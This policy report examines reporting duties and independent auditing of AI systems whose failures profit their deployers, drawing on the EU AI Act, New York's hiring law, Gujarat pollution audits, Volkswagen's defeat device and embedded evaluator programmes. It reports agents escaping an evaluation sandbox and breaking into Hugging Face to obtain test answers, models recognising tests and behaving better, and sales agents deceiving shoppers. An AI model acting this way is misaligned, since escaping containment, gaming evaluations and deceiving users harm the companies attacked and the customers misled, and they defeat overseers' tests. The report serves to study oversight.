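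Suppose a retailer's AI sales agent tells shoppers that a product does things it cannot do. Selling is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The Act bans some harmful forms of manipulation, but the ban does not require anyone to report breaches. Article 55 could require the developer of the underlying model to report the false claims only if they caused something like serious harm to property, and thousands of people overpaying by €20 each may not qualify. The American laws cover deception only when a model deceives its developer, not when it deceives shoppers.

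A model that helps competing landlords raise rents together is not on the high-risk list either. Competition law may forbid such coordination, but it does not generally require landlords or the software company to report themselves. RealPage's settlement provides for a court-appointed monitor, but the settlement came three years after journalists drew attention to the company's software.

| Failure | AI reporting duty that might apply | Who is bound | Does that party gain from the failure? |
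|---|---|---|---|
| Biased refusals of public care, EU | Articles 73 and 26(5) | Tool's maker and contractor | Yes, both |
| Biased refusals of care, US | None | Nobody | – |
| Deceptive sales agent, EU | Article 55, in extreme cases | Model's developer | Yes, through fees |
| Deceptive sales agent, US | None | Nobody | – |
| Rent-pricing model, EU or US | None | Nobody | – |

More general American laws do not fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella list the main ones. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. Neither requirement covers the three examples, because in each the model harms people without anyone breaking into a computer or leaking a file. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, but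 only after it learns of them.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of thresholds

A prominent test of reporting laws came in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a closed computing environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the evaluation.

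California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank. Arnold and Llerena had already explained why it might not. Nobody was physically hurt, so only the deception clause could apply. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the clause's condition about the test's purpose was arguably met. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because an intrusion that did limited financial damage falls far short of mass injury. A report is meant to start an investigation, but a company would often need to investigate before it knew whether these conditions applied.

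OpenAI notified the EU, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Fischer and Presta also doubt it, because the breach caused no death, rights violation, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

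The public would have heard about the breach without any of these laws. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. The victim was a technology company with records of the attack, a large audience and nothing to gain from keeping quiet. A patient who loses nursing care usually has none of these advantages. GovAI points out that recent incidents came to light through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, by the firms they had breached and by government evaluators.

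Lowering the reporting thresholds to cover another Hugging Face breach would not cover the three profitable failures. The federal practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A tool that refuses too many claims does not meet this definition, because it does the job its operator gave it and stays within its controls.

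### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law doesn't require them to report incidents. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer, which benefits from the tool, decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

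Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing has no automated hiring tool, has decided that its tool is not covered, or is ignoring the rule. Employers also have a reason to decide that their tools are not covered, since an audit that revealed bias would be useful evidence against them in a discrimination lawsuit.

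The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved in the decision. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

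That comparison is the most useful evidence of how much the result depends on the inspector, because the law, the companies and their incentives were the same in both reviews. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, since the auditors also had to judge which tools the law covers. But an employer watching the department's record would have had little reason to fear being caught.

### Proposals to widen the duties

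GovAI's brief, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to establish which agent did something
- specify which data developers must preserve
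- test safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly
- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these are designed for events like the Hugging Face breach, where a developer may be embarrassed or sued but does not earn money from the failure. A safe harbour could help there but would do little to persuade the nursing-care contractor to report. Independent investigations and preserved data are more promising for profitable failures, because an investigator could use the records whether or not the company cooperated. But GovAI's duties fall on frontier developers, and the most important records of a refused claim or a raised rent usually belong to the deployer.

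The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, argues for moving beyond those developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, respond to New York's RAISE Act, which defines the models it covers partly by the computing power used to train them. They argue that this cannot account for agents, whose risk depends more on how independently they act, where a business uses them and what tools they can operate. Open-weight models also make it hard for developers to observe incidents. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy models. (Matias also worked on the study of Local Law 144.)

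Matias and Zhang's proposal would bring the contractor, the retailer and the landlord under a reporting law, though they also have the most to lose from an honest report. Matias and Zhang recognise that the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they propose cheaper reporting systems and strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. For profitable failures, disclosing conflicts of interest would probably help a regulator more than cheaper reporting, because it would show which companies' lack of reports is the weakest evidence that nothing went wrong. A deployer could state, for example, whether it saves money when its model refuses a request.

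### The case for narrow duties

There are good reasons to keep reporting duties narrow. A duty to report every harmful decision could produce more reports than a regulator can review. In the earlier invented example, one deployer's model made 60,000 harmful decisions in a year. Companies also need to know in advance what the law covers, and compliance costs money. The European Union justified its postponement partly by saying that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

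Broad duties can also discourage the work that uncovers failures. Hoefer notes that a candid report could help someone suing the company. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only if it assesses its risks, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to assess them badly or not at all. Discrimination, fraud and price-fixing already have their own laws and regulators, so a lawmaker might reasonably reserve AI reporting for dangers that nobody else monitors.

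Arnold and Llerena nevertheless favour wider duties. They argue that current state laws require so little information that covering more events would add little burden for companies, and that lawmakers could keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. They also point out that a law triggered by mass deaths or enormous damage requires companies to report events the government would have heard of anyway.

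Narrow duties to report make sense for urgent warnings, such as the theft of a powerful model. They work badly for failures that customers profit from, because the harm is often spread across thousands of small decisions, none serious enough to report. Existing regulators do not solve this problem, since they too need somebody to tell them that a model is discriminating or misleading people.

Reporting totals regularly would avoid much of this difficulty. A company that uses a model to decide claims could tell the regulator every three months how many requests it received, how many it refused and how many refusals it reversed on appeal. It would not have to admit fault or decide whether each refusal was an incident, and the regulator would receive one table instead of thousands of reports. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports for models that developers use internally, partly because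 they save time. The totals would still come from a company that benefits from the model's failures, so an inspector would need to check them.

Reports from other people can supplement both kinds of duty. In a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase propose combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public, and adding an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Laws that protect whistleblowers can also bring in reports that an employer would not make.

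### How much a fine can achieve

Suppose wrongful refusals save a deployer €10 million a year, and reporting them would certainly lead to a fix and cost nothing else. If the deployer considers only that saving and the fine for silence, it reports when dF exceeds €10 million. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for breaking Article 26 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger.

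| Deployer | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery above which it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | 17% |
| Large company, turnover of €400 million | €15 million | 67% |
| Small mid-cap, turnover of €100 million | €3 million | None is high enough |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real thresholds would usually be higher. Discovery may also end the savings and bring lawsuits or other penalties, which would lower the thresholds. For the smallest of the three companies, most of the incentive to report would have to come from those other consequences. California's limit of $1 million per violation raises the same problem on a larger scale. Even if the law covered a profitable failure, a frontier developer could earn far more than $1 million from it.

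If no regulator examines refusals, a fine of €60 million deters companies as little as one of €3 million. Inspections make the same fine a stronger deterrent, and inspectors can find the failure even if the company stays silent.

The 2026 amendments give the AI Office strong powers to investigate. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, order it to keep data and give access to its AI systems, and appoint independent experts. It can use many of these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint. If a company does not cooperate, the Office can impose payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. But these powers mainly cover companies that build both the model and the system based on it, and AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities will supervise most other deployers, including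 a contractor that buys its tool from another company. The duty to report will achieve very little unless those authorities draw their own samples of refusals, which would give the contractor a reason to report before they inspect it.

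## Choosing testers and auditors the beneficiaries do not control

An inspector can find failures that nobody reports, but a company that profits from those failures may have hired the inspector. Five questions help to judge how much control it has:

- Who selects the tester?
- Who pays the tester?
- Who controls the tester's access to data?
- Who can stop or cut what the tester publishes?
- Who can withhold the next contract?

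If no beneficiary appears in any of the answers, the tester is an independent channel, meaning a reporting channel that no beneficiary can select, pay, deprive of data or silence.

The five questions apply to beneficiaries at every level. If an insurer hires a firm to audit its claims model, the answer to all five is the insurer. If the model's developer hires the firm instead, the insurer no longer controls the audit, but the developer earns fees from the insurer and may not want to upset it. Public bodies can also be beneficiaries. If a welfare agency saves money when its model refuses benefits, an auditor who reports to the agency's head is no more independent than one hired by the insurer.

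### Polluting factories in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested new answers to several of these questions. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and making up the readings, even though they had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

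The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign about half of the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid, at a price it negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
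| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew about | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the repeat checks |

In the ordinary system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. The reform cut the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors in the reformed system also reported pollution readings 50 to 70 per cent higher.

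Actual pollution fell, although someone who saw only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had made it worse. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed both groups of factories and found emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, a modest drop relative to the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

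Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully when the factories they audited had not chosen and paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors are well paid but nobody checks their work, a factory can still bribe them. If somebody checks but the factory still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the second year's accuracy payments helped.

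The reform left some problems in place. About 30 per cent of the factories in each group submitted no audit report in the first year, and in the second year the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls properly just for that day. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for factories and auditors to find ways around the new system.

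### Copying the reform for AI audits

A regulator could use the same design for insurers that decide claims with a model. Each insurer would pay a levy into a central fund, and the regulator would assign auditors at random and pay them from that fund. A second firm would review a random fifth of the cases without seeing the first firm's verdicts.

If an auditor falsifies ten verdicts and the second firm checks a fifth of the auditor's work, the chance that it reviews at least one of the false verdicts is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Honest experts sometimes disagree, so one mismatch would prove little, but a pattern of mismatches that all favour the insurer would be hard to explain as honest disagreement.

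Medical judgement is harder to verify than a pollution reading, and two firms may agree because both are too lenient. The regulator could test for this by adding files with known errors to each auditor's sample and counting how many the auditor finds. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from a 2012 theoretical paper, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it.

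The regulator also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second. If only three firms understand claims models, and all three also sell consulting to insurers, assigning them at random will not make them independent. The regulator would have to bar them from consulting for the insurers they might audit, or train its own staff.

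The extra cost is probably manageable. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was 21,000 rupees (about $420 at the time) more per audit than the average factory paid. Auditing a claims model would cost far more, but insurers would share the cost.

### How road tests caught Volkswagen

Even an independent tester can get misleading results if the product recognises the test. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had run. The software kept the emissions controls fully on during tests but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease.

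Buyers had little reason to report this. They couldn't see the gas, and their cars had good mileage and lively engines. The official laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars behaved differently during the test, so they could pass without the leniency that some of New York's garages showed.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions during ordinary driving. The ICCT expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers put portable emissions equipment in three cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on city streets, highways and mountain roads.

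On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the California regulator's laboratory tests. The gap between the laboratory and road results was the important clue, and the BMW's results showed that a diesel car could do much better.

The ICCT published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for an update that California's regulator found did little good. It admitted to the software in September 2015, only after regulators threatened not to approve its models for the next year. Engineers with no legal powers had found the failure, but it took a regulator who could keep the cars off the market to end it.

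Volkswagen did not choose or pay the engineers who tested its cars, did not supply the cars, and could not stop the engineers from publishing. An insurer's claims model is harder to test independently because, unlike a car, which anyone can rent, an outsider can get access to it only by asking the insurer.

The same problem affects AI tests. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons testing a finished model is not enough. Even if the model doesn't recognise the test, a deployer can cheat, for example by giving an inspector's account stricter settings than its customers get.

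An inspector should use ordinary accounts, write requests the way real customers do, and give no warning. It also helps to compare an announced test with an unannounced one. If a shopping assistant hides sponsorship in 2 per cent of answers when the company expects an inspection and in 30 per cent when it does not, the difference is strong evidence of a problem. The inspector can also examine past decisions, since a company cannot change how its model behaved last year, though it can delete the records.

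### METR inside Anthropic

AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

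Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes these terms from Anthropic's announcement.

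METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had wider redaction terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR began the work in August, so it may have been under an earlier agreement.

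Anthropic's reason is plausible, since the report was about how quickly the company is improving its models. METR could also freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR says much of it could be interpreted in several ways. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redactions mattered less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

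METR still disagreed with Anthropic under this arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic did not pay METR for the acceleration assessment but let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks.

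*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. The objection about authority is the most serious one when customers profit from a failure. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold shows that Anthropic will accept some criticism, but a finding that drove away a large group of customers would be a harder test.

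Another of Anthropic's evaluators has a more direct commercial interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it knows how they use models, which most evaluators don't, but they are also its clients. If a model's errors saved those clients money, Accenture could lose business by reporting them.

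### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

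Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, sets out the terms of its six-week pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the cost of computing. It must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

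Other terms limit OpenAI's control. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and could act on findings that the public never sees, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless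 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

That rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But it would make a profitable failure much harder to find, because the company could decline to confirm the remarks that revealed it. STAT's investigation of naviHealth, for example, relied heavily on staff accounts that naviHealth would hardly have confirmed in advance.

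Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI than an assessment written for the public.

OpenAI's terms also allow for delays before publication, which it calls "responsible disclosure periods". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September ask assessors to give it time to fix what they find. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it, but less sense for flattery or hidden sponsorship, because users can protect themselves from these only once they know. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* applies the cybersecurity practice of warning the developer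 first mainly to security flaws. A contract should set a maximum delay so that a company cannot keep asking for more time.

### What model evaluators do not see

These assessments concentrate on common interest risks, which are dangers the developer also wants to avoid, such as a model that secretly works against it. Giving the developer some control over the assessment is therefore less risky than it would be if the assessors were looking for a failure that brings in revenue.

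Evaluators also rarely see how deployers use a model. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use. An assessor could spend months inside the company without seeing an insurer's refusals, a landlord's rents or the prompt that tells a travel assistant which airline to promote. The assessor might find that the model tends to favour whoever writes its instructions. That would be a useful warning, but an inspector would still have to visit the deployers to learn whether anyone was harmed.

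An auditor should state which model, deployer settings, sampled decisions and dates the audit covers, because a deployer can change a prompt the day after. Otherwise, a certificate that a model was "independently evaluated" could reassure patients even if nobody has examined the claims tool that uses it.

### Government institutes

Government institutes are more independent of developers in some ways. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, so a developer cannot punish them by withholding a fee. But both have relied largely on agreements with developers to test models before release, and a developer that gives access voluntarily can give less next time.

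Publication can also depend on the developer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with both institutes and private testers, and that it had reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". This leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. The institutes also publish their own research, but they may hold back details to protect national security or keep a developer's cooperation.

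A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may also prefer to raise problems with them privately rather than publish a critical report. An institute that can demand access by law, publish without a minister's approval and keep its budget after an unwelcome finding would be much more independent than one that depends on goodwill.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Since October 2025 they have been able to apply for non-public data to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. A national regulator, not the platform, decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

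The platform can still ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if handing the data over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. This is better than a private agreement, under which the company would decide for itself, but a determined platform can still cause delay.

A separate part of Article 40 covers access to data that is already public, and nonprofit groups outside universities can use it too. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing this access. The fine shows that the right can be enforced, although it came two years after the Commission opened its case.

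The right to non-public data could give researchers the platform's fraud estimates and a random sample of the ads people saw, which searches of the Ad Library cannot provide. But Article 40 does not cover insurers, clinics or landlords, or AI developers whose services the EU has not designated as very large platforms or search engines. Researchers generally need permission, a court case or another law to get those organisations' records.

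### Undercover accounts

A tester who poses as an ordinary customer does not need the company's permission. New York's inspectors did this at garages, Reuters journalists did it with Grok, and Ofcom planned to use accounts it controlled to audit X. A company that does not know it is being tested cannot select the tester, prepare for the visit or delay the report.

The method suits services that anyone can use. An inspector could give a tax assistant the finances of an invented person whose correct tax bill is known, then repeat the test with a hundred others. The inspector could also change one detail at a time, such as by sending a shopping assistant the same request from accounts that differ only in the address, to see whether its prices depend on apparent wealth.

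An undercover account shows only the outputs that one customer receives. It is also hard to use for testing a model that makes decisions about real people. For example, a private researcher who submitted an invented insurance claim might be committing fraud. A regulator could get legal authority to submit invented claims, or could recruit patients who agree to share their real claims and medical records.

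Companies can also shut testers out. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads from volunteers through a browser extension. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. The researchers replied that the volunteers had agreed to take part.

### What independence costs

Testers who are freer to publish usually have less access. An undercover customer can publish anything but sees only the model's answers, while METR's staff see much more inside Anthropic but have to accept redactions, so neither could fully replace the other. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, but testers cannot learn from these how the company monitors its own agents.

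Access also does little good if nobody acts on what the evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programmes may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or little influence on decisions. If the company publicly promised to respond to each finding by a fixed date, outsiders could at least see which ones it had ignored.

Strict independence rules can exclude people who know the subject. Many of the best evaluators have worked for AI companies, have friends there or hope to work there later. A regulator that excluded all of them might be left with auditors who are easy to mislead. It could instead ban financial interests, require a waiting period between evaluating a company and joining it, and pair an experienced specialist with an auditor from another field. For a health insurer's model, a doctor with no connection to the insurer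 may be more useful than a second AI expert.

The legal risk falls mainly on small teams. A company's terms of use often forbid fake accounts, automated requests or attempts to get around safeguards, and a tester who breaks these terms may be banned or sued. A US federal court ruled in 2020 that researchers who planned to use false profiles to test job websites for discrimination would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. The ruling reduces the risk of prosecution but does not stop a company from suing for breach of contract. In 2024 many AI researchers asked developers to promise not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith. Such a promise helps, but a company can withdraw it, so legal protection would be safer.

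Combining methods can reduce these drawbacks. Undercover tests can cheaply show where a problem may be, and the regulator can then demand the records that would confirm it. Evaluators inside the developer can look for the cause. If all three lead to the same conclusion, the company's control over one of them matters less.

### Scoring the arrangements

The table scores each answer 2 if no beneficiary has a say, 1 if a beneficiary has some influence, and 0 if a beneficiary decides. Free computing from the company under test counts as some influence over payment. The scores for public bodies are based on the assumption that the government does not profit from the failure.

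The lowest score matters more than the total, because a tester whom nobody can silence will still find nothing if the company withholds the data. The last column shows how much of the product's actual use the tester sees, since a test with a perfect score can still be unrealistic. The row for assigned claims auditors describes the system proposed above, in which the auditors have legal powers to demand records and publish findings.

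| Arrangement | Selection | Payment | Data | Publication | Next contract | What the tester sees of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer hires its own auditor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whatever the insurer provides |
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The factory on days it expects a visit |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | The same, plus unannounced repeat checks |
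| Road tests of Volkswagens | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Emissions in ordinary driving |
| METR inside Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Much of the developer's own use, little of deployers' |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Selected tests and transcripts, little of deployers' use |
| Government institute testing by agreement | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Usually the model, not the deployer's service |
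| Vetted researchers under Article 40 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Records of the largest platforms and search engines |
| Regulator's undercover accounts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | What an ordinary customer sees |
| Regulator assigns claims auditors at random | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | A random sample of the insurer's decisions |

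## Hearing from the people harmed and from employees

When a company profits from an AI model's failure, the people harmed and the company's employees may know about the failure without sharing the profit. The people harmed want it fixed, but they usually see only their own case. Employees may see the whole pattern, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it.

### What affected parties need

A patient's complaint can help expose a faulty claims model only if she knows that a model was involved, why the insurer refused her claim and where to complain. Somebody also has to combine her complaint with other patients' complaints. New York City's hiring law showed that a complaints office achieves little when few people know that software was used to assess them.

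The EU's AI Act meets some of these needs, even for people who never used the model.

| Need | What the AI Act provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Article 26(11): deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them | Starts in December 2027 |
| A reason | Article 86: people whom such a decision seriously affects can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer writes the explanation |
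| A place to complain | Article 85: anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the national authority | No right to a ruling or compensation |
| Combined complaints | Consumer groups can bring collective lawsuits over breaches | Nobody has to look for patterns |

Article 85 gives the broadest of these rights. A patient's doctor, a campaign group or a pedestrian could use it to complain. But the complaint must concern a breach of the Act, and many failures that customers profit from are not breaches.

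The right to an explanation is much narrower. From December 2027, it should help a patient if a contractor refuses her publicly funded nursing care. It will not help a tenant whose landlord follows a pricing model or a stranger in an altered photo, because no listed system has made a decision about them. A deployer can also truthfully explain one refusal without revealing that it wrongly refuses thousands of other people. The patient should ask what the model recommended, whether a person reviewed the recommendation and which evidence counted against her, because those answers are the easiest to compare with other patients'.

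EU data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about fully automated decisions, though a company may argue that an employee made the final decision. The United States has no general equivalent. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when a model made the decision, but landlords do not have to explain how they set rents.

### Combining complaints

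An office can answer thousands of complaints and still miss what they have in common. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* discusses the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply. Academics have found troubling trends in these complaints, but the paper reports that no enforcement or legislation is known to have resulted from studying them as a whole. Under this arrangement, a company can settle with everyone who complains and continue the practice they complained about.

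Health agencies monitor the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System for side effects that appear unusually often, and have discovered several this way.

The proposal for AI follows the vaccine model. People report specific experiences with one named system, and an administrator combines the reports over time. Certain patterns trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version of the model. The administrator can be the company that runs the system, a business that uses it or an outsider. The company that runs the system can fix a problem fastest but can also ignore it. An outsider knows less but can go to the press or the courts, and is the safer choice when the other two profit from the failure.

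People can sometimes combine their evidence without the company's help. For a 2021 study, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install a browser extension and flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of the videos they flagged, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare, a project that collects pay data from rideshare drivers, helped them organise and contributed to new legislation.

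### A test for uneven harm

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, provide a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The test compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone exposed. Suppose patients over 85 make 20 per cent of the requests an insurer receives but 35 per cent of the complaints, which is 1.75 times their share of the requests. The insurer may be treating them worse, or they may complain more readily:

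share of complaints / share of people exposed = relative harm × relative readiness to complain

Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative readiness is the number of complaints the group makes per harmful decision, divided by the average number. If the over-85s are at most 1.25 times as ready to complain as the average patient, their rate of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. The overall reporting rate cancels out, so the analyst does not need to know whether patients complain about one harmful decision in ten or one in a thousand.

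The test runs continuously as complaints arrive:

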